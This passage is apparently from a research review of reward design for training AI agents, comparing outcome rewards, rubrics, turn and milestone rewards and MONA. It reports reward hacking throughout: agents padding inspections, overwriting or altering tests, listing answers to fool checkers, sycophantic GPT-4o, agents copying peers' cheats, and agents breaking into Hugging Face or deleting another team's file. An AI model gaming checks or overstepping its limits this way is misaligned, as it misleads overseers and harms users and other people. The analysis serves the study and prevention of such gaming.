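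*Rubrics as Rewards* and *Chasing the Tail* show that a good rubric can be a better reward than another imperfect judgement of the whole answer. Neither compares a rubric with an exact answer checker on the same questions, which would be a harder test. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer checkers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. But the checkers and rubrics covered different questions, so this work doesn't show what happens when a designer adds a rubric to a task that already has a checker.

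### More criteria, better criteria or a better judge

The evidence is clearest that a better judge helps, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge and kept the rubrics the same. The evidence that better criteria help is also good. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge the same and improved the results by revising the rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues found that four general criteria applied to every question worked less well than criteria written for each question.

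The evidence is much less clear on whether the number of criteria matters. The revisions in *Chasing the Tail* often changed both the content and the number of criteria. For example, the rubric for the eye question grew from nine to twelve. Gunjal and colleagues reported a score of 37.2% with all their criteria and 34.9% with only the essential ones, but those two rubrics also differed in the kind of criteria. Removing the pitfalls also shortened the rubric, and the score stayed at 37.2%.

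*Rubric Dropout* (2026) comes closest to varying the number of criteria. At each training step, it drops a random fraction of them and scores every attempt at a question on the rest, which should make it harder to earn the reward with a fixed template. Over many steps, though, the model is still scored on the whole list. As with hidden weights, any benefit may therefore come from the way GRPO rescales each group's scores rather than from the randomness.

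None of these experiments varies the number of criteria alone. A direct test could use three, six or twelve criteria drawn at random from the same rubric, with each selection fixed throughout a run and the same judge in every run. An independent panel could count the criteria the judge wrongly credited and rate the quality of the answers.

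## Experiments with partial credit and turn-by-turn rewards

An agent that edits a video or searches the web may take dozens of turns, each made up of some text, one or more tool calls, and the results. A single score at the end gives little information about which turns helped. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained the same agent in three ways: with an outcome reward alone, with an added reward for every turn, and with a turn reward that faded to zero partway through training.

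### An editing agent that kept looking

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their trailers. They trained the agent on 716 tasks and tested it on the other 81, which came from six films not used in training. The agent had to pick the shots for a stretch of trailer (content selection), put shots in order (narrative sequencing), choose where each shot starts and ends (rough cut), or add dialogue, music and transitions (fine cut). It had up to 100 turns per task. Training lasted 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update.

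A fixed rule scored the first two types of task by comparing the agent's choices with the real trailer. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contributed 60% of the score for a rough cut and all of it for a fine cut. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assigned the turn rewards of 1, 0 or −1. A turn scored 1 for new information relevant to the task, a verified correction, or an edit that clearly advanced the work. Routine file operations and status reports received 0, and errors or persistent repetition received −1. The researchers rescaled each turn's score relative to the scores of other attempts at the same turn number, then added it to the outcome advantage at half weight.

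| Training reward | Content selection | Narrative sequencing | Rough cut | Fine cut | Overall | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome alone | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and fixed turn reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and fading turn reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

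On everything except fine cuts, the agent did worse with the fixed turn reward than with the outcome reward alone. On content selection, it did worse than before training. It scored 0.482, about the same as the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every clip offered.

The agent earned its turn rewards by inspecting more and more material. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone, and looked at 144 images instead of 84. Late in training, it often used up its budget gathering evidence and never delivered an edit. A film always has another frame to inspect, and a new frame can count as new information. The judge's rule against repetition applied only when the agent issued exactly the same command and got the same output three turns in a row. After update 30, the turn reward kept rising while the outcome score fell.

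The judge may have made no mistakes, as with the mathematical solutions that split one sum into several steps. Each look may have told the agent something. But the agent now took 70 to 85 turns on every type of task, while the agent trained on outcomes took 32 to 38 on the three shorter types and 65 on fine cuts.

Because Zhao and colleagues rescaled the turn scores, the scores don't cancel when an agent retraces its steps, as potential-based rewards would. The rescaling may also have penalised finishing, as an example with invented scores but the researchers' own formula and judging rules shows. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts look at a new shot and earn 1. The eighth has already written its edit and ends with a status report, which earns 0. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the final turn gets −2.47, or −1.24 at half weight. If half of the attempts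 succeed, including the eighth, the outcome advantage for a success is only 0.94. The total is −0.30, so training would discourage the turn that ended a successful attempt.

The fading run began as a copy of the fixed run at update 20. The weight of the turn reward then dropped from 0.5 to 0.06 by update 25 and to zero by update 30. The two runs also used the same judge, so most of the later difference probably comes from the fading. The agent kept some of its new habits, such as looking at 130 images per attempt, but it finished far more often.

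Fine cuts account for nearly 90% of the fading run's overall lead over the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward can't distinguish. On fine cuts, the turn judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns as positive and 36% as negative. On the other types, it rated 43% to 55% as positive and 9% to 12% as negative.

Another possible explanation is that training on one judge model's preferences raised the scores given by the other, since both belong to the Gemini family. Fine cuts were the only tasks on which a judge model decided the entire outcome score. On the two task types scored by a fixed rule, the fading run was slightly behind on one and ahead on the other. The researchers also trained each version only once, and they chose when to fade the reward after seeing the fixed run go wrong. Anyone applying the method to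 a new task would need an outcome measure to know when to fade the reward.

The researchers also tried an even finer signal, training the agent to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy had the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as without training. When it had another model's suggestion for each turn, the score fell to 0.044 and the average attempt lasted only 12 turns. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so the comparison isn't fair. There was no reward to game, so a detailed signal can fail for reasons other than gaming.

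### Approval instead of later results

The turn judge rewarded the agent for what each turn had found. An overseer could instead judge whether a turn is a sensible next move for the task as a whole. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), to prevent exploits that span several steps. The overseer looks ahead when scoring a step, but the algorithm trains each step only on its own immediate score, regardless of what happens later.

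Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that follow, so it reinforces any early move that makes later rewards easier to get, even if nobody understands why the move works. One setting in the MONA experiments is test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code. The table gives a simplified version with invented numbers. The agent writes the tests in its first step and the code in its second, and it earns a reward of 1 if the code passes the tests.

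| First step | Overseer's approval | Chance that the code passes | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Trivial tests | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Adding the overseer's approval to ordinary training isn't enough here, because trivial tests raise the later reward by 0.6 and the overseer prefers thorough tests by only 0.4. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't influence the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise trivial tests as a trick, as long as it rates them below thorough ones.

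Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two-step language-model tasks that modelled delegated oversight and encoded reasoning, and in longer gridworlds (simple simulated environments) that modelled an agent tampering with a sensor. MONA prevented multi-step gaming that ordinary training caused, without detecting the gaming or using any information that ordinary training lacked. Because the settings were designed to contain multi-step exploits, the results show that the mechanism works but not how common such exploits are in practice.

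The drawback is that the agent can't learn from later success either. Suppose an unusual but honest set of tests would raise the chance of passing to 0.9 by making the problem clearer, but the overseer doesn't see why and gives it 0.5. Ordinary training would add the two and credit the tests with 1.4, so the agent would learn to write them. MONA would credit them with only 0.5, so the agent would keep writing the ordinary thorough tests, which get 0.7. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. Such agents would find it hard to learn better plans that people wouldn't have thought of, so the loss in performance depends on how far ahead the overseer can see.

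The approval also has to come from the overseer's own judgement of the step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends one of the experiments, points to a problem that the original paper left open. The protection may weaken as the approval depends more on results the agent has achieved, until the method is simply ordinary reinforcement learning. The same problem would arise if the overseer forecast results very accurately and approved whatever step was most likely to end in passing tests, because trivial tests would again earn the most approval.

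MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the example, the agent could write thorough tests and then store their expected outputs in its code. This trick happens entirely in the second step and earns full marks. The agent could also learn to write first steps that impress the overseer more than they should. The designer decides what counts as a step, and longer steps leave more room for such tricks. If the whole task is one step, there are no later rewards to cut off, so MONA offers no protection.

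The editing agent's exploit was of this single-step kind, since every extra look immediately earned its own reward. Cutting off later rewards would not have stopped it. An overseer might have stopped it by asking whether an eightieth look was worth taking, because the answer depends on how much of the budget is left rather than on whether the frame is new.

### Milestones for an agent that uses a phone

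A designer can reward only a few important turns instead of scoring every one. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. When an agent completes a task, a language model turns that attempt into a short list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If the agent later finds a better route, the model updates the list. In later attempts, the agent earns extra reward for reaching the milestones in order.

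A small neural network compares the description of the agent's action with the description of the next milestone. If the two are similar enough, the agent earns their similarity score. The paper calls the milestones verifiable, but its reward formula doesn't check the state of the phone, so an action with the right description earns the reward whether or not it had the intended effect. The reward is connected to the environment indirectly, through milestones taken from attempts that completed the task.

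Other parts of the design limit how much an agent can gain from this. Only the next milestone on the list counts, so an agent can't collect the same one repeatedly, the way the racing boat collected its items. The outcome reward stays throughout training, and the milestones' weight shrinks with each pass through the training tasks. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward.

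Failed attempts are rewarded more generously. Every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones the attempt reached, and the steps that reached them earn a bonus. If an attempt reaches four of five milestones and then fails, each of its steps earns a base reward of 0.8 before weighting, even the steps that did nothing useful. On a competition problem, Clay and colleagues gave partial credit that grew exponentially with each further intermediate result. If each of five results were worth twice as much as the one before, reaching four would earn 15/31 of the full credit, or about 0.48, and the model would have more to gain from finishing.

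Zheng and colleagues compared the milestones with an outcome reward and with a process reward for each step. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed on two benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Outcome reward | Process reward | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, AndroidWorld | 18.1 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
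| 7 billion parameters, AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 39.7 | 36.2 | 44.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 |

The milestone reward scored highest in every row. Because the benchmarks measure whether the agent completed the task, the agent couldn't have achieved these gains just by wording its actions to match the milestones. The ordinary process reward scored higher than the outcome reward in two rows and lower in two, but it did not collapse as the turn reward did in video editing.

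Zheng and colleagues stress the results on hard tasks, where the success rate was 19.0% with milestones, 14.3% for the untrained model and 9.5% with the outcome reward. These rates match four, three and two successes out of 21 tasks. The differences may therefore amount to one or two tasks, so the overall lead on AndroidWorld is better evidence.

### A search agent with five rewards

The signals so far came from judge models or from a neural comparison of texts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose local signals came from fixed rules. The agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, answers factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Its outcome reward was an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer. If the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Curie", it earns 0.67.

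The agent trained on that score alone often answered from memory or ignored what it had found. Verma therefore added a reward for grounding, which depended on whether the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. Verma also penalized the number of searches, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls. A program calculated these from the transcript, and the total reward was a weighted sum.

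By step 500 of training, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right, and the training score was rising. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of the answers counted as grounded. At step 1,302, training collapsed and the agent's responses became overlong. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

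Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but in these figures accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000. Step 1,302 marks the collapse, so the gaming went on for at least 300 steps while the training score looked healthy. The size of the drop is uncertain because the validation set used during training had only about 36 questions from each source. If the two averages come from six such sets, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points.

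The text also describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but the figures show only about one search per question at step 1,000. One search makes more sense given the reward, since every search carried a penalty and an answer taken from the first page counted as grounded even if it was wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a careful agent that searches several times is right 40% of the time. If its search penalties cancel its grounding reward, it earns 0.4 on average. A wrong answer copied from the first result might earn 0.5 for being grounded and using few searches. The agent can therefore learn the worse habit of copying the first result even if every check is accurate.

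Verma's remedy was to let the other signals count only when the answer was at least partly right. The reward became

$$F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{the other four signals}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The copied wrong answer now gets no reward, while the careful one still gets 0.4. But the multiplier also cancels the penalties, so a wrong answer gets the same zero reward after twenty searches as after one. And if every answer to a question is wrong, the agent learns nothing from any of the signals. VeriGate, the method for mathematics, has the opposite rule. It uses a step grader only when every attempt fails, because it is meant to supply a signal where the answer checker gives none. Verma instead wanted to stop the agent from sacrificing right answers to collect rewards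 for good conduct.

Verma blames the collapse on the weighted sum, but a later set of runs doesn't fully support this. An agent trained on the F1 score alone also collapsed after searching excessively, and Verma stopped that run at around step 600. The run that used the weighted sum without the multiplier did not collapse, though its accuracy was worse than with the multiplier. Verma argues that a model has nothing more to learn once it exhausts a single reward, while several different rewards rarely run out together. In this case, the local signals made gaming possible but seem to have made training more stable. Some of the tests that removed one signal at a time did not finish, so it isn't clear which signals were responsible.

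### Whether the kind of local signal predicts the result

The local signals in these studies ranged from a judge's opinion to a rule that a program could check.

| Local signal | What scored it | Could the agent earn it without succeeding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful turn, fixed weight (Zhao and colleagues) | Judge model | Yes, at every turn | Gaming, and a lower overall score than outcome alone |
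| Useful turn, fading weight (Zhao and colleagues) | Same judge model | Only until the reward faded | Highest overall score |
| Milestones (Zheng and colleagues) | Similarity of two texts | Yes, but each milestone only once, at a shrinking weight | Higher success rate than outcome alone |
| Grounding and economy, summed (Verma) | Fixed program | Yes, in every answer | Accuracy fell as the reward rose |
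| Grounding and economy, multiplied (Verma) | Same fixed program | No | Higher accuracy than the sum |

The kind of scorer predicts the results poorly. Of the three editing agents trained on rewards, the best and the worst had the same turn judge, and Verma's exact rules did not prevent gaming. The third column predicts them better. In both cases of gaming, the agent could keep collecting the local reward instead of doing the task. The successful versions gradually reduced the reward, gave each part of it only once, or made it depend on a right answer. Five results from three tasks can't establish a rule, especially since the designs differ in other ways. The strongest evidence is the pair of editing runs, which were identical for their first 20 updates.

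Partial credit for the outcome test itself is a different case, because the local signal and the outcome reward then depend on the same checks. In an appendix to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared all-or-nothing credit with proportional credit on programming problems where a model could overwrite the tests. Gaming began slightly later with proportional credit, but the difference was not significant, and it ended up about equally common under both rules. This is to be expected, since an exploit that passes every test earns full credit either way.

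## Recorded cases of gaming under each kind of reward

Developers also run into gaming while training systems for other purposes, and some publish what happened. These cases are less controlled than the experiments, but some involve products that people were already using. The most useful accounts describe what earned the reward, what the system did, how much of the real task it failed to do, and how the gaming was discovered.

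### A boat, a bicycle and a robot arm

The racing boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. It did not finish the race, which was the real task. Anyone watching the boat could see this failure, but it did not show in the score.

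DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, which suggests that the designers had added them to a reward for finishing. OpenAI describes them as the game's own scoring system and mentions no separate reward for finishing. The boat case therefore shows what can happen when local signals replace an outcome reward, but it provides little evidence about adding them to one. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, much as checking one answer in ten kept training stable in the PURE experiments.

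Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward for the roughly half of each lap that headed towards the goal, and the other half went unpunished. The potential-based rewards in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* would have cancelled out over each lap. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the task.

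Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, combined an outcome reward with rewards for sub-goals. Their simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack the bricks. The team therefore added rewards of 0.125 for having the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres, compared with 1 for stacking it.

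Three failures occurred during the design of rewards for a robot arm learning to grasp and stack bricks. In one, the grasping reward was calculated from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned it by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm picked up the brick with a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the third, the arm sometimes kept hold of the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

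An arm can get stuck holding the brick even if stacking earns far more reward. It earns reward at every step of a 150-step attempt. Suppose it is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and stacking would take ten steps without any reward. Holding on earns 25, while trying to stack earns 90 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trying is therefore better only if it works more than 28% of the time, and an arm that has never stacked anything will succeed less often than that. Stacking is the best policy under this reward, but training can settle on holding before the arm learns to stack.

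Popov and colleagues solved the full task by adding another local signal, which rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm moved the brick towards its place on the other brick. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also trained the arm without local rewards, using only the reward for stacking, by starting each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Training took less than the equivalent of an hour's practice on 16 robots. This method requires a working controller or a person to demonstrate the task.

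### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

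Changing the weights alone can produce this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the honest answer scores 0.1 higher overall. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

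OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish a comparison without the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed. It also gave no figure for how much worse the answers were.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback the model had just learned to collect, so a trial is unlikely to expose a model that games ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. After monitoring the update for two days, the company concluded that something was wrong, and it began restoring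 the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a milder problem to one reward component. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The source was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problems without those words.

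The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT, partly because its instructions asked for playful language. A local reward can also change behaviour in answers it doesn't score. OpenAI applied this one only to answers in the Nerdy style, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers during training. Some of the model's answers then became training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

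The goblins did little harm, and they were hard to notice because a single one in an answer looks harmless. OpenAI first measured them only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in the resulting check. Finding the cause took several more months, but the Nerdy reward stood out immediately once staff compared the rewards. With only a single overall score, the same comparison could have shown that goblins raised the score, but not which part of the reward was responsible.

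### Passing the answer check without finding the rule

An answer checker can work correctly and still check too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that described the cars of several trains and labeled each train eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a rule that explained the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the rule to the trains in the puzzle and passed it if it gave the right direction for every train.

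Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of writing a rule. A list always passes the check, just as a program that stores the expected outputs passes its tests. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule in which a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through all of them.

To catch both versions, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and kept everything else the same. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Out of 1,000 puzzles, the test detected shortcuts by GPT-5 on 4, by GPT-5 mini on 83 at its highest reasoning effort, and by GPT-5 nano on 368. On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut on 74%, so the original checker would have reported a success rate of about 77%.

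Helff and colleagues stress that extra reasoning led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. But its rate of honest solutions to the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% to 23% to 44%, so the extra reasoning went into both.

They also report that shortcuts appeared only in models trained with answer checkers. That comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, which were trained with answer checkers, took no shortcuts. GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts.

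Better evidence comes from two training runs that differed only in the checker. Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, once with the original check and once with a check that renamed the trains. Under the original check, the reward and the honest score rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the reward was about 3.5 points higher, on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. Both runs used an outcome reward, so improving the final check removed this exploit without splitting the reward.

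### Coding agents and their tests

Besides storing the expected outputs, coding agents can interfere with the tests. Helff and colleagues cite earlier reports of agents that overwrote tests, replaced the scoring functions, deleted the lines that compared results, or made the program exit before a test could fail. Fresh inputs defeat stored answers, but they don't help if the agent can edit the test that uses them, so the designer has to run the tests from a copy that the agent can't reach.

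Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models to measure how often agents cheat when they know what the check is. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated after seeing it. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

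Vaid tested how finished models respond to a stated rule and did not train them with a reward. The results are still relevant to how easily systems find exploits. When agents share their work, an exploit found by one may become available to all of them.

Tests of finished agents have also produced more serious behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

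Sometimes an agent reaches the stated goal without faking anything but does damage along the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It would have passed a check of the final result alone, because it really had freed the space.

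### Whether each kind of reward attracts its own kind of gaming

The boat and the coding agents suggest that systems might game local signals by repeating or padding whatever earns the reward, and outcome signals by faking the final check. The table sorts the cases by the signal involved. In the build cache case, the goal comes from a test, and the rewards used to train the agent are unknown.

| What earned the reward | What the system did | How much of the real task was lost | What gave it away | Fits the hypothesis? |
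|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Local signals* | | | | |
| Hitting targets (boat) | Circled, hitting the same three | All of it | The boat's path, not its score | Yes |
| Riding towards the goal (bicycle) | Rode in circles | All of it, in early runs | The bicycle's path | Yes |
| Lifting a brick (robot arm) | Held the brick and never stacked it | The stacking | The arm's movements | Yes |
| Lifting a brick (robot arm) | Flipped the brick over | The grasp and the stacking | The arm's movements | No |
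| Lifting a brick (robot arm) | Used a grip unsuited to stacking | The stacking | The arm's movements | No |
| Users' ratings (GPT-4o) | Flattered and agreed with users | Not measured | Monitoring after release | No |
| Nerdy style (ChatGPT) | Added goblins and gremlins | Little | Word counts, then a comparison of rewards | Partly |
| *Outcome signals* | | | | |
| Right directions for all trains (GPT-5 nano) | Listed the trains by name | 74% of the hardest puzzles passed with no real rule | Changing the names | Yes |
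| Passing tests (coding agents) | Stored the answers or altered the tests | Whatever the program should have done | Fresh inputs or protected tests | Yes |
| Freeing space (build cache) | Deleted a file in use | None of the stated goal, but another team lost its file | A test built to look for side effects | No |

The hypothesis clearly fits three of the seven local cases. The goblins fit only partly, because the model repeated them across conversations and did not need to fill a single answer with them. When the arm flipped the brick, it faked the check on a sub-goal, just as a coding agent fakes a final test. The unsuitable grip involved neither repetition nor faking. The arm did lift the brick, but in a way that ruined the next step. GPT-4o's flattery changed the character of its answers without needing extra length or repetition.

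The training experiments also include exceptions to the pattern of models gaming step rewards by adding work. The video-editing agent that kept inspecting new frames and the models that split simple sums into many steps fit the pattern, but the models that sent empty replies to a step grader earned their reward by doing less. Extra work also appeared under an outcome reward, when a model trained on a learned grader's final verdict padded its answers with an easy, unrelated problem.

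A narrower hypothesis fits better, that a system can profit from repetition only if it can collect the reward more than once, as it could with the targets, the ride towards the goal and the lifted brick. A user rates each answer once, so the model gains nothing by repeating itself within that answer and has to impress the user instead. Faking can happen under either kind of reward, because a check on a step or on a result may measure the wrong thing. Giving each reward only once would therefore have stopped the boat from circling but not the arm from flipping the brick.

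This match is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were new, because the boat and bicycle cases helped inspire the idea that local signals invite repetition and so can't independently test it. The cases also differ in the kind of system involved, not only in the reward. The visible failures in the table mostly come from simulated vehicles and robots, and the subtle ones mostly from language models. Gaming of local signals may look easier to notice only because researchers recorded so many of the early cases in games and robotics.

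### Why a list of cases can't give a rate

Several researchers collect cases of reward gaming, and the best-known list is by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind. Such a list proves that a kind of gaming can happen and shows designers what to look for, but it can't show how often gaming happens, because that requires the number of training runs as well as the number of failures.

Recorded cases can't show which kind of reward is gamed more often, because nobody knows how many systems were trained with each kind or how much of the gaming was reported. Suppose a list contains 30 cases under local signals and 20 under outcome rewards. If developers had trained 3,000 systems with local signals and 1,000 with outcome rewards alone, the rates would be 1% and 2%, so outcome rewards would be riskier despite having fewer cases. Now suppose that half of the gaming under local signals is reported,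 because people retell striking failures such as a burning boat, but only a tenth of the gaming under outcome rewards is, because a stored answer looks like a correct one. The true numbers would then be 60 and 200, and the rates 2% and 20%. Other assumptions would make local signals riskier.

Larger collections have the same problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents from users' public posts, which it describes as reports, not verified events. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, with 217 under reward hacking and 45 under test tampering. The collection doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, which is presumably far larger. Its headline categories describe what the agent did, not the reward that trained it, which people who post about an agent's mistakes usually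 have no way of knowing.

Developers rarely publish training runs in which nothing went wrong. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a partial exception. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to make models learn gaming through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. They then chose to focus on the GPT-OSS family, which carries the habit over much more readily. That choice is sensible for studying gaming, but it means future results will come from models selected because they cheat.

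### Current cheating rates

Standardised tests can give a rate of cheating, because the testers know how many times they ran each model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated when run as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of all 20 models.

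Gray Swan does not say how the developers rewarded these models in training, so the rates can't show whether outcome rewards or local signals lead to more cheating. The rates for Google's models alone differ by a factor of nearly eight, and the cause could be the reward, model size, other training or something else. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. An agent could therefore score badly by being careless with other people's files, even if it never tried to fool a check.

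In one of Vaid's experiments, with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone could therefore show much less cheating than the same model would produce in a team.

Testers also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to review the full record of each run in its cybersecurity tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Asking the models about their cheating can't replace these reviews. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the British testers questioned five models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong in less than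 half of cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in its tasks so that a program, rather than a reviewer, can detect whenever an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted exploits, although they might still find others. The same method could show how the reward affects cheating rates if a developer trained two copies of a model, one on outcomes alone and one on outcomes plus local signals, and tested both on the same planted exploits.
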